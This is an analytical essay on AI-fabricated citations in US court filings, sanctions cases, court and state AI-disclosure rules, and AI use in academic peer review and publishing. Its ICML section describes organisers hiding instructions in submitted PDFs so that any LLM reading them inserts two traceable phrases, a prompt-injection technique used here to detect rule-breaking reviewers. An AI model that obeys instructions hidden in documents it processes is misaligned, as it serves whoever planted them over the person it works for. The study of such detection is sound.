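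The difference makes sense because making lawyers report every harmless slip they found in their old filings would flood judges with the kind of trivia that worried the Supreme Court in *TSC*, while a ban on lying would not. So LoDuca's lie about his holiday would break the rule even if nothing in Mata's lawsuit depended on it. This is stricter than the securities law in *Basic*, where a false denial breaks the law only if the fact it hides is significant.

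When a lawyer cites a fake case in good faith, the rule against knowing falsehoods doesn't cover it at first, and only Rule 11 applies. Once the lawyer learns the case is fake, they have to correct the filing if the false statement is material. It was material in *Mata* because the invented decisions were the main support for an argument the plaintiff needed to avoid dismissal.

### How often it happens

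Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI systems made up. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and occasionally if AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He warns that the list doesn't cover every fake citation. It held 912 cases worldwide when its newest entries were dated November 18, 2025. By the start of June 2026 it had 1,058 from the United States alone, about 40% of them filed by lawyers and the rest by people representing themselves, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The US total had nearly quadrupled from about 275 the previous October.

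The growth doesn't show how fast fake citations are spreading. Opponents and judges have learned to look for them, and volunteers send Charlotin cases that he might otherwise miss. But as UNC Law Library points out, a count of rulings includes only the cases in which someone got caught and a court wrote about it.

The October figure comes from *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn's Stanford analysis of Charlotin's American entries. She found 160 cases involving people without lawyers and studied the 114 that involved lawyers. Solo practitioners made up half of the 129 firms and offices responsible, and firms of two to 25 lawyers made up another 40%. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 64 cases and the defendant in 35. The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcies and family disputes. Only 34 rulings or case files named the AI tool. Half involved ChatGPT,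 but nine mentions were of tools from Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services.

These numbers don't prove that small firms are more careless, because small practices dominate the American legal profession and Pfefferkorn had no count of how many briefs each kind of firm files. Large firms may also have more staff to catch a fake case before filing. But the pattern seems relevant to intent. Pfefferkorn writes that in many of the cases the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools can be wrong. An overworked solo lawyer who trusts a chatbot is a different sort of offender from Saniger, who allegedly knew that his automation rate was close to zero.

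### Three appeals over a fireworks show

Glenn Whiting sued the city of Athens, Tennessee, and several of its officials over an incident at its 2022 fireworks show. His lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, filed three appeals with the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee* (2026), Judge John K. Bush wrote that the briefs contained more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact, not counting possible typing errors. One brief cited a nonexistent 2022 decision, "Jones v. Hamilton County," for the standard that appeals courts use to review a certain penalty for lawyers and litigants. A real 2023 case of that name does support the standard. But the brief also cited the fake decision to show that people without lawyers are exempt from the penalty, although the court in the real case upheld the penalty.

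The judges ordered Irion and Egli to supply copies of every authority they had cited and to explain how they had checked them. They also asked who had written the briefs, whether anyone had ghostwritten them and whether the lawyers had used AI. Irion and Egli provided none of this. They replied that the order was void because the court's clerk had signed it, and they accused the court of harassment. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the judges therefore never found out whether AI was involved. Mealey's *6th Circuit Sanctions Attorneys $30,000 For AI Errors In COVID-Protest Appeal* (2026) is less careful, since its title attributes the errors to AI without proof.

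*6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* (2026), by the law firm Dinsmore & Shohl, puts the sanctions at $116,315.09 and calls them probably the largest yet for hallucinated briefs. That total appears to be wrong because it includes a $45,000 fine for each lawyer, on top of the other side's legal fees, claimed at $26,315.09, and double its court costs, which were zero. The lawyers must pay the fees and costs jointly, but Judge Bush fined each of them only $15,000 for all three appeals together. He chose that figure partly because the misconduct ran through three cases, and the firm seems to have multiplied it by three.

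| | Dinsmore & Shohl's count | With the fines Bush ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Other side's legal fees | $26,315.09 | $26,315.09 |
| Double costs | $0 | $0 |
| Fines on the two lawyers | 2 × $45,000 = $90,000 | 2 × $15,000 = $30,000 |
| Total | $116,315.09 | $56,315.09 |

The lower total assumes that the court allowed the fees in full.

The judges imposed the fees and the fines on different legal grounds. Under Rule 38 of the appellate rules, a court can make someone who brings a frivolous appeal pay the other side's fees and double costs, even if they didn't mean any harm. Citing fake cases was enough to justify the fees. Rule 38 doesn't allow fines, so the judges based those on their inherent authority to protect the court, which requires bad faith. They inferred bad faith partly from the briefs, since any reasonable lawyer would know that a case is hopeless if its only authority is "a figment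 of imagination", and partly from the refusal to explain.

Bush also listed reasons for severity that had little to do with the citations. Tennessee's highest court had censured Egli in 2017 for a lack of candour, and a federal court had suspended Irion for five years in August 2025 for lying to it. Both men had defied an order and scolded the judges, when most people caught with fake cases apologise. The penalty did not depend on whether they had used AI. Bush adopted a California court's line that no court paper should contain a citation that a lawyer hasn't personally read and verified, whatever its source.

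### Four invented cases in Cleveland

Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, represented a security company in a lawsuit against the city. In a May 2025 brief, she cited four cases that don't exist. That September, Judge Pamela Barker (2025), in *Safe Choice, LLC v. City of Cleveland*, ordered her to produce them or explain why she couldn't. Wilson sent 1,395 pages that she said contained every case in the brief, but the four weren't among them. She then said she had meant to cut them and the wrong version had been filed. At an October hearing, she brought copies of three unrelated cases before conceding that she couldn't find the four. She had used an AI research assistant called AMICUS, whose maker advertised it as reliable and able to back its answers with authentic sources.

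Barker wrote that nothing generally stops anyone from using AI to research or draft a brief. She found that Wilson had broken Rule 11 by citing the four nonexistent cases and misrepresenting seven real ones. For instance, Wilson had cited an opinion for a point about conspiracies, though the word "conspiracy" never appears in it. The supposedly correct version of the brief that Wilson handed over at the hearing contained the same seven misrepresentations and was a further breach. Barker scolded her for not admitting that the four cases didn't exist, but declined to hold her in contempt or penalise the delay. The $7,500 penalty was therefore for what Wilson had filed, and Barker did not need to find that Wilson had lied.

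The Supreme Court of Ohio went much further on November 24, 2026, when it unanimously suspended Wilson indefinitely. *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (Kasler, 2026), a public-radio report, attributes the suspension to the AI-made cases. *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (Court News Ohio, 2026), from the court's own news service, reports that the court suspended her both for being dishonest about the four cases and for other violations, and that the complaint against her concerned five client matters. In one of them, a couple whose commercial building needed roof repairs won $625,000 from Wilson for malpractice after she neglected their lawsuit against a roofing company. By then she owed more than $647,000 in judgments, just over 1% of it for the fake cases, and at her disciplinary hearing in March 2026 she had paid none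 of the court-ordered penalties.

The formal findings on the AI matter are narrower than the word "dishonest" suggests. According to Court News Ohio, the disciplinary board found that Wilson had broken the rules against making claims without support in law and knowingly disobeying a court. The Court News Ohio report does not list Rule 3.3 for this matter, although Barker had written that such conduct plainly violates Ohio's version of the rule. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a lawyer whose only fault was a fake citation.

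Such lawyers usually receive lighter penalties. In November 2025 rulings listed in Charlotin's database, a federal judge in Texas admonished a lawyer over an invented case, a judge in California admonished another who had corrected the citations in later briefs, and a judge in Connecticut imposed a $500 fine for three invented cases. Candour doesn't guarantee leniency, but no lawyer in these rulings received a penalty close to an indefinite suspension.

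### Why it doesn't matter who invented the case

A citation represents that a court decided a particular case and said what the brief reports. Judges follow earlier decisions because of the authority of the court that made them. One of the cases ChatGPT invented in *Mata*, "Miller v. United Airlines", was attributed to the appeals court whose rulings bind Castel. If he had believed the case was real, he might have thought he had to follow it, and he would have been just as mistaken if a law student had invented it.

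A Missouri case in Charlotin's database comes close to testing this. Lawyers for the insurer Liberty Mutual filed a motion with two invented citations, then reported the errors themselves a week later and blamed typing mistakes and poor eyesight. The judge didn't believe them, but later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person had made the errors without AI. The database still records a $1,000 fine, an order to pay costs and an order for one lawyer to withdraw.

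A fake case can matter even when the point it supports is correct, as with the review standard in Whiting's brief. On a but-for test it wouldn't, because the judge would have applied the same standard anyway. Bush rejected that defence, quoting an Alabama judge's answer to it: "absolutely not; period; end of story; all stop". His practical reason was that the judges could no longer trust anything in the briefs and had to check every citation themselves. A reasonable judge therefore still learns something important from a fake case cited for a settled point, namely that nobody checked the brief. Similarly, the paint supplier's good work in *Kousisis* did not excuse its lie about how the work was done.

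Judges also depend on the other side to expose false citations, but the other side can't always do so. The Connecticut judge noted that the opponent had no lawyer who could have spotted the three fakes. Even a warning label may not stop fake cases from spreading. Castel attached the fake Varghese opinion to his ruling, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both initially loaded its text into their databases, with links from its citations to other fake cases. Both services removed the text within days.

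A judge can test a brief's argument without knowing who wrote it, and judges know that the lawyer who signs often didn't. If Schwartz had used ChatGPT to draft every sentence but cited only real cases that he had read, his silence about it would probably have been immaterial. The best counterargument is that disclosure would warn the judge to check the citations more closely. But a lawyer who signs has already certified that they made a reasonable inquiry. If they did, the warning adds little, and if they didn't, the false certification is the more serious deception. Graham's (2025) *Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* requires lawyers to identify AI-assisted passages, but it still holds whoever signs responsible for the whole filing, whether or not they used AI.

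## Should lawyers have to disclose AI use? Florida and New York

American courts were arguing about undisclosed authorship before lawyers used AI. Someone who can't afford full representation may pay a lawyer only to draft the court papers, then sign and file them "pro se" (representing themselves). The judge doesn't know that a lawyer wrote them unless somebody mentions it.

The American Bar Association's *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007), also known as Formal Opinion 07-446, lets lawyers help unrepresented people write court papers without telling the court, for two reasons. The first is that the help is "not material to the merits of the litigation". For example, a lawyer's drafting doesn't make a claim for unpaid wages any more or less valid. The second answers the usual objection that judges read unrepresented people's papers generously, so a client with a hidden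 lawyer gets leniency meant for amateurs. The association's ethics committee argued that good help will be obvious to the judge, who then has no reason to be lenient, and that bad help gives the client no advantage.

The other reason is that the lawyer "is making no statement at all" to the court about their role. The committee thought this omission would become dishonest only if the client claimed to have had no legal help and the claim could be attributed to the lawyer. The opinion replaced the association's 1978 position that the papers should at least reveal that some lawyer had helped. It applies only where no law or court rule requires disclosure.

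Six years earlier, a federal appeals court had taken the opposite view in the Tenth Circuit case *Duran v. Carris* (2001). Arthur Duran, a New Mexico landowner, had sued a developer under racketeering law after a boundary dispute. He lost and appealed, apparently without a lawyer, but his former lawyer, Harry Snow, had helped write the brief.

The judges called this a misrepresentation by both men. Court rules require lawyers to sign the papers they file for clients, so a brief with only Duran's signature implied that he had no lawyer, and the judges read briefs from people without lawyers more generously. The missing signature also shielded Snow from responsibility for what he had written. The court ruled that any lawyer who helps draft an appeal brief must sign it, but only gave Snow a warning.

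The two bodies disagree about whether judges in fact read a brief differently when they think an amateur wrote it. The Tenth Circuit's judges ought to know how they read briefs, so their view is strong evidence under *Escobar*. But they weakened their point by adding that a litigant who has had some help with drafting may still deserve some leniency. *Opinion 742* (2010), from the ethics committee of the New York County Lawyers' Association (NYCLA), mostly sides with the American Bar Association, but it advises lawyers to give notice when a court is obviously making allowances for someone it believes to be unrepresented. The Restatement's second test leads to the same advice, because a lawyer who sees that happening knows that it matters to this judge whether the litigant had a lawyer's help.

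Neither reason in *Duran* applies to a lawyer who signs a brief that an AI system drafted, because the judge gives the brief no special leniency and the person responsible for it has signed it. The committee's assurance that good help is obvious on the page is no longer reliable, however. An AI system can present an invented case in fluent legal prose, so a polished filing from an unrepresented person no longer suggests that someone competent checked the law. In *Biglow v. Dell Technologies Inc*, the Tenth Circuit has since warned a man representing himself about his apparent misuse of generative AI in a reply brief and several motions.

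### Judges who want to be told

Judge Brantley Starr of Texas issued the first order on AI in court filings in 2023. By February 2024, about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal trial judges had issued orders, most of which allowed AI if filers disclosed it and certified its accuracy, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. Hundreds of state and federal judges had followed Starr by November 2025, according to Cole's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025).

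Judge Vernon Broderick added such a rule to the Southern District of New York's *Individual Rules & Practices in Civil Cases* (2025) that October. Anyone who uses a generative AI tool to prepare a filing "must disclose that AI has been used". If the tool drafted any of the text, they must also certify that they have checked that portion, including every citation and quotation. Broderick can strike out a filing that breaks the rule or punish the filer. He exempts information from AI built into legal search engines such as Westlaw and Lexis. This exemption is generous, since those companies' tools also appeared in Pfefferkorn's cases.

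Other courts ask for more. Judge Nina Wang's order, the District of Colorado's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence ("AI") in Court Filings* (2025), requires a certificate on every filing, whether or not anyone used AI, signed by everyone who helped draft the filing. Her sample wording names ChatGPT and includes a statement that the client agreed to its use. José Arteaga, a Pennsylvania magistrate judge, wants filers to name the tool and identify the AI-generated portions, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California, in San Diego, has had a "Disclosure and Certification" form for AI use since January 2026, as announced in its *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025).

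Orders like these change what a lawyer's silence about AI means. A lawyer who drafts a brief with ChatGPT and doesn't mention it has normally made no statement about authorship. In Wang's court every brief must include one, so a lawyer who certifies that nobody used AI when somebody did has lied to a judge, and could face discipline under Model Rule 3.3 even if every citation is real. In Broderick's court, a lawyer who used AI and left out the required notice would break the judge's rule. It is less clear whether the omission would also be a misrepresentation, because *Macquarie* treats breaching a duty to speak as separate from making a misleading statement.

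### Florida replaces disclosure with a promise about citations

Several of Florida's judicial circuits had adopted AI disclosure orders by the spring of 2026. On May 28 the Supreme Court of Florida overrode all of them in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026). The court called the local orders "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns" but objected to the patchwork of duties they had created. Since June 15, Florida courts have not been allowed to impose their own rules requiring filers to disclose AI use or certify accuracy.

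In their place the justices amended rule 2.515, which sets out what a signature on a court paper means. A signer already represented that they had read the document, that to the best of their knowledge there were good grounds for it, and that they weren't filing it to cause delay. They now also represent that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers lawyers and people representing themselves. A judge who finds the representation false can, after hearing from the signer, impose penalties from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

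The new promise is stricter than both the older one about good grounds and Rule 11 because it isn't qualified by "to the best of the signer's knowledge." As the promise is worded, a careful lawyer who is fooled by a fake case has still made a false representation, although the judge can choose not to punish it. A Florida judge also doesn't need to find out whether an AI system was involved, a question Whiting's lawyers never answered.

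The justices' stated complaint was about inconsistency, and they never wrote that authorship is irrelevant. But they also wrote that the amended rule removes the need for disclosure requirements, which is true only if the point of disclosure was to keep false citations out of court. A judge who wanted to know for some other reason whether a machine had written a brief could not find out from the new signature.

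### New York advises against disclosure

New York gave its reasons more directly. The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts*, signed in March 2026, created Part 161 of the court rules, which took effect on June 1 and applies to civil and criminal cases. Part 161 states that courts should not prohibit the use of AI to prepare papers if filers meet their usual duties. Because those duties "already apply to all submissions, regardless of whether AI tools were used", lawyers and parties "should not be required" to disclose AI use. According to Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation*, the advisory committee behind the proposal thought a disclosure mandate would be impractical and counterproductive.

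Part 161 comes with a model rule that judges may adopt. Under it, anyone who uses an AI tool has to review the paper independently. By signing, they certify that they did so and that the paper contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". The words "other material" make the rule broader than Florida's new clause. An invented medical study in a brief about a back injury would break the New York model rule, while in Florida it would have to fall under the older promise of good grounds.

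Both states therefore treat accuracy as what matters to a judge, and both rely on the signature already required on every filing to certify it. Florida forbids local disclosure rules, whereas New York only says that disclosure shouldn't be required, then lets each court write its own AI rule and encourages it to use the model rule. Before Part 161 took effect, Justice Nancy Bannon, who hears commercial cases in the state's trial court, required each submission to include a certificate that nobody had used AI or that someone had checked all the AI-generated text. Part 161 doesn't plainly oblige her to drop this requirement. State rules don't bind federal judges either, so a Manhattan lawyer could owe a disclosure to Broderick, perhaps one to Bannon, and none to another state judge.

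### What a judge gains from being told

The best argument for disclosure is that it prompts lawyers to check their work. Lawyers who don't know that AI tools make mistakes learn it from the certificate just before they file. Disclosure also helps the judge know what to check, which is most useful when the other side has no lawyer to notice a fake citation, as in the Connecticut case.

In *Perez v. Evans*, a case from Broderick's court listed in the law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker of AI orders, a man representing himself stated seventeen times in one filing that he was using ChatGPT. The filing still contained invented citations and quotations. Broderick called such errors "a tremendous waste" of everyone's time but imposed no penalty, partly because the man had been open about using AI. In this case, disclosure warned the judge but did not make the filer check his work. The ruling came in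 September 2025, about a month before Broderick's rule, and the man had not had to certify that he had verified anything. Requiring a certificate might have made him check, although filers who sign under Florida's rule make much the same promise without mentioning AI.

Some judges have concluded that the orders aren't worth the trouble. Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a magistrate judge in the same Colorado court as Wang, has declined to issue one, and argues in *Between hype and fear* (2026) that mandatory disclosure doesn't necessarily make filings more reliable. Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his order after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate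 but dropped the idea in June 2024, while reminding lawyers and litigants that "I used AI" would not be an excuse.

A notice also helps a judge only if it is specific. Arteaga's version marks the AI-generated portions, so the judge can see where to look. A general statement that someone used AI on a forty-page brief doesn't identify which parts to check, and as more lawyers use these tools, it will appear on so many briefs that judges stop reading it. Disclosure probably helps people representing themselves the most, since they may never have heard of a hallucinated citation. But a plain warning on the court's website or filing form could teach them the same thing, and Florida's order expressly leaves its courts free to give such warnings.

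Lawyers also object that disclosure exposes their preparation, which the law protects from opponents as "work product". A March 2026 ruling by Dominguez Braswell in *Morgan v. V2X* suggests that this worry is overstated for the simplest disclosure orders. She held that the protection covers a self-represented person's use of AI to prepare a case but not the name of the tool, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI* (2026). The objection is stronger against a rule that makes filers mark which sentences AI wrote, because that may reveal more about how they developed their argument.

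### The Colorado ruling and the New York bill

Disclosure orders have survived a constitutional challenge. In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, the plaintiff asked Wang to withdraw her reference to the standing order on AI. He argued that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied him due process and equal protection, intruded on work product and amounted to legislating from the bench. On April 17, 2026, she rejected these arguments in one sentence, calling them "without merit."

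The passage gives no further reasoning, and Wang was ruling on what appears to be her own order, so other judges may want more before they follow her. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, makes the argument that the ruling leaves out. Courts already make lawyers certify a brief's word count and disclose who paid for certain outside briefs, and these requirements generally don't face First Amendment scrutiny. The comparison is convincing, but it also shows that the ruling settles little about materiality, since a judge can require a word count without thinking that a brief's length affects who should win.

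New York's legislature may yet reverse the policy in Part 161. Assembly Bill 8546 and two companion senate bills, including *NY S02698* (New York State Senate, 2025), would require disclosure of generative AI in civil cases. Under the Assembly version, anyone who drafts a paper with generative AI would have to attach a separate affidavit disclosing its use and certifying that a human has verified the content. In *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, a New York State Bar Association article, Paykin (2026) points out that the bill defines generative AI so broadly that it would cover grammar checkers, translation software and software that makes scanned faxes searchable. The Federal Court of Canada has a narrower rule, which asks for a declaration only when AI created content and exempts tools that merely suggest changes to a person's writing. This is close to the line between AI-generated and AI-assisted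 work.

The bill was still pending when Paykin wrote in July 2026. If it passes, it will override the court system's policy, and lawyers will have to swear to a fact that the state's court administrators thought judges didn't need to know. The bill sets no penalty of its own. A lawyer who swears a false affidavit would risk a perjury charge, but one who used AI and attached no affidavit would not.

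## Research papers and peer review

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest conferences in its field, and a paper there can carry as much prestige as a journal article. In March 2026 its organisers rejected 497 submissions, about 2% of the total, regardless of merit. Each had an author who had agreed not to use AI when reviewing other papers for the conference but had used it anyway.

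### Two phrases hidden in a file

ICML requires qualified authors to review papers in return for having their own considered. For 2026, it assigned each reviewer one of two policies. The stricter one banned large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, except for accidental use through tools like search engines and spelling checkers. The looser one let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could require their paper's reviewers to follow the ban if any of them who reviewed also accepted it. According to the organisers' account, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), every reviewer under the ban had either chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

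To catch violations, the organisers hid instructions in each PDF telling any LLM to put two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the odds of any given pair were below one in ten billion. A reviewer who uploaded the file and pasted the LLM's answer into the form would usually submit both phrases. Someone then read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instructions and was only mentioning them. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review covered by the ban.

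ICML's organisers caught 506 reviewers who had broken a promise not to use an LLM, in a total of 795 reviews. Of these, 398 were reviewing in return for submissions of their own, and the organisers rejected those 497 papers. Papers usually have several authors, so the rejections must also have hurt colleagues who had broken no promise. The other 108 reviewers had no submissions that depended on their reviewing. The organisers deleted the flagged reviews and expelled 51 reviewers who had used an LLM in more than half of theirs. In an update eight days later, they thanked reviewers who had written in to accept responsibility, but the post gives no figures for appeals. Offenders may also face consequences elsewhere, because ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* lets the organisers keep a list of people who break the rules and share it with other conferences and journals.

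### What the promise settled

Agarwal and colleagues wrote that they were making no judgement about the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. They didn't need to, because the reviewers' promise had already largely proved materiality. Each reviewer knew that ICML cared, which is enough under the Restatement's second test, because ICML had told them which policy applied and repeated it on every paper they reviewed. People submitting 7,041 papers, 29.4% of those in the main track, had demanded the ban and accepted it for themselves in exchange, so a reviewer could hardly claim to think that nobody minded. When the organisers learned the truth, they threw the reviews out, and under *Escobar* that reaction is the best evidence of materiality.

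A reviewer who agreed to the ban on AI in good faith and then used AI the night before the deadline did not lie when she agreed. But the reviewing software reminded her of the ban on each paper, so by submitting her review without saying she had used AI, she implied that she had followed it.

The question is harder when no one has made a promise, as with the conference's area chairs, who oversee reviewers and recommend decisions. ICML gave them no specific guidance on AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey after the conference in which 75 of 160 area chairs said they had used an LLM for the role. Nearly half of those who described their use had the LLM combine the reviewers' opinions. An author might feel cheated if she learned that a chatbot had summarised the case against her paper, but the area chair had told her nothing about how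 he worked. It is also unclear what a reasonable author would assume or want. Among respondents, 53.9% favoured a trial of fully automated reviews, clearly labelled and alongside human ones, and 29.9% opposed it.

Breaking an express promise isn't always material. The ICML ban applied even to a reviewer who wrote her own critique and had a chatbot fix the English. Editing a reviewer's own text was among the uses that survey respondents were most willing to allow. Her breach is like the use of foreign staplers in *Escobar*, a real violation that the other side might well overlook. The hidden phrases couldn't detect her breach if she never uploaded the paper.

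### What the ban changed

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment during the review process. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed the looser policy, the researchers switched a random 10% to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews were about 7% longer under the looser policy, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher. The researchers also assigned some reviewers to a policy at random, then compared the two groups' scores on 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. The scores differed by 0.002 points.

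The experiment compared the policies, and many reviewers ignored theirs, so a reviewer caught breaking the ban can't use these results to show that her AI use changed nothing. In the survey, 165 of the 732 reviewers who said they were under the ban (22.5%) admitted using an LLM, even though the researchers had excluded everyone the organisers had caught. Under the looser policy, 36.5% admitted doing something it explicitly prohibited. An AI detector, which can make mistakes, classed 48.2% of reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, against 35.4% for the other group. The ban evidently reduced AI use, but by much less than its wording implied. An average difference near zero could also hide some papers that were rejected because of a careless AI review and others that were accepted because of one.

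Her argument is also about the wrong decision. ICML was deciding whether to use each review, and it deleted those that broke the ban. A lie about AI use was therefore material to the organisers even on a but-for test, whether or not it changed any paper's score.

### What authors have to declare

The rules for authors are less consistent. A biologist who writes her own paper and then has a chatbot smooth her English should declare this if she submits to a journal owned by Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*. The publisher's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* asks authors to declare AI-assisted copy editing, which an earlier version exempted. She would probably not have to declare it at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher in computer science. ACM requires full disclosure of AI used in the research or writing, and recommends putting it in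 the acknowledgements, but exempts edits that only affect language (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026, *AI Disclosure with DAISY*).

If the chatbot also suggested her hypothesis, she would have to disclose it at both. Springer Nature sorts uses of AI into green, amber and red. Polishing language is green. Drafting summaries or suggesting experiments is amber, so the author must check the output and disclose the use. Generating hypotheses, analyses or conclusions and "presenting them as human-derived" is red and not permitted. This rule concerns deception more than AI, since much of the same work is allowed if the author is open about it. The guidance sets no penalty for breaking the rule.

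The *Science* journals banned AI-generated text in January 2023 and treated it as misconduct. That November they began to accept it from authors who mentioned it in the cover letter and acknowledgements and gave the tool, its version and the prompts in the methods section. Editors could still turn down a manuscript that used AI inappropriately.

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). According to Journal Metrics, a blog about publishing, authors now have to name the tool and version, state its purpose and confirm that people checked the content. The blog reports that failing to disclose may be misconduct "in some circumstances", but also says that it is misconduct whenever disclosure was required. The first wording leaves room for a biologist who forgot to mention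 that she used AI to correct her grammar. *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, requires disclosure of AI use where applicable and "human-originated insight" in certain formats, according to the rheumatology news site RheumNow. In those formats, editors are asking for a person's thinking as well as accurate content, so an author who hides that the thinking came from an AI misleads the journal about something it asked for.

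The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another big machine learning conference, set a clearer threshold for 2026. It told authors and reviewers to disclose any LLM use, but reserved rejection without review for papers with extensive undisclosed use. This is close to a materiality test, because everyone must disclose LLM use but the heavy penalty applies only when the undisclosed use is substantial.

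None of these publishers accepts an AI system as an author. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors not to list one and holds people responsible for the accuracy of anything an AI helped produce. Springer Nature reasons that an AI cannot take accountability for the work. Someone has to answer readers' questions, correct errors and face any investigation.

ICMJE's long-standing criteria let a person qualify as an author by critically reviewing a draft that somebody else wrote, if they also contributed to the research, approved the final version and agreed to answer for it. A name on a medical paper therefore implies that the person took part in the work and stands behind it, but not that they wrote the text. That implication is false if they let an AI system do the analysis and never checked it. Springer Nature's declaration of AI use, placed at the end of the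 paper, is more specific, and it is misleading if it mentions only language editing when the AI also produced the hypothesis.

### How few authors declare it

Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, write that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose LLM use. They cite a 2025 article by BaHammam but give no sample or method, so it is unclear whether the figure covers submissions or published papers, or how many journals. It is weak evidence on its own, but other counts are also low. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite a review of more than 2,000 medical education articles, 2.5% of which had a disclosure, usually one that did little more than name the tool and accept responsibility. Two research letters reported disclosure rates of 3.3% to 5.7% for manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals, according to Awesome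 Capital's blog post *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026). At the JAMA journals, 68% of the disclosed uses were for correcting or refining language.

These rates aren't directly comparable with a 2024 survey, also cited by Ahmetoglu and colleagues, in which 81% of 816 researchers had used AI somewhere in their work. That survey counted people, while the disclosure studies counted papers. The 81% would also include researchers whose use didn't need disclosure, such as a chemist who once asked a chatbot to explain a statistical test. The ICML survey is better evidence that researchers break rules they know about, because its questions were about a particular ban.

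Authors have a motive not to disclose AI use. Castellacci and colleagues report that readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learn that AI helped with it. But authors can also leave out a declaration by honest mistake. Ahmetoglu's team describe an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people did creative tasks alone, with AI, or with a mixture of the two. A week later, participants often misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own, especially after the mixed tasks. A researcher who fills in a declaration months after drafting may therefore give a false answer without knowing it, and so without scienter.

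A better disclosure form might help. Ahmetoglu's team built one that asks authors about each kind of AI use and turns their answers into a statement. In a study with 31 academics, the form produced longer and more complete statements than they wrote unaided, and it didn't make them less comfortable about disclosing. Direct questions also remove the ambiguity of silence, because an author who ticks "no" has made an express statement that is either true or false.

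Low compliance makes it harder for journals to treat silence as deception. Editors must know that many of the papers they publish had undeclared help from AI, and they publish them anyway. A contractor under *Escobar* would use such a record to argue that the requirement was immaterial. The argument is fairly strong for language polishing but weaker for AI-generated analysis, because suspecting undeclared AI use in general is different from knowing that an AI did the analysis in a particular paper. Journals could strengthen their position by acting on the cases they discover, as ICML did.

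### An AI-written grant application

The consequences are more serious when the government pays for the research. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, announced that from that September it would not treat an application as the applicant's original ideas if AI had substantially developed the whole application or any section of it. If NIH discovers this after awarding a grant, it can refer the researcher for a misconduct inquiry, refuse to cover costs, or suspend or end the grant.

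Suppose a cell biologist wins a $2 million grant to study how zebrafish regrow heart muscle. An AI system proposed the hypothesis, designed the experiments and wrote the application. She read it, agreed with it and submitted it through her university without mentioning the AI. The experiments go well, and she reports the results honestly. The False Claims Act would apply if she knew the application was false and if the falsehood was material under the "demanding" standard in *Escobar*.

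An application presents its ideas as the applicant's, and since the NIH rule took effect, a researcher would struggle to claim that she understood it differently. In her case the representation is false, and she knew what the AI had done, though her university probably didn't. If she had supplied the hypothesis and the experiments and used the AI only for the prose, she could argue that it had not "substantially developed" anything. NIH's phrase is vague enough that a court might agree with her, or at least doubt that she knew her application was false.

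The government's best argument for materiality is that NIH pays for a researcher's judgement as well as a list of experiments. Over five years she will have to decide what to do when the fish don't heal as predicted, and the proposal is part of the evidence that she can. Castellacci and colleagues argue that AI-written proposals give funders less evidence of a researcher's ability for this reason. The lie would also have affected the outcome if NIH does what it announced.

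Her lawyers would reply that how NIH treats such grants in practice matters more than its announcement. They could add that NIH adopted the rule partly to limit the number of applications, after one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round, and that she sent only one. Under *Escobar*, the defence would be strong only if NIH had kept paying other grants it knew were AI-written.

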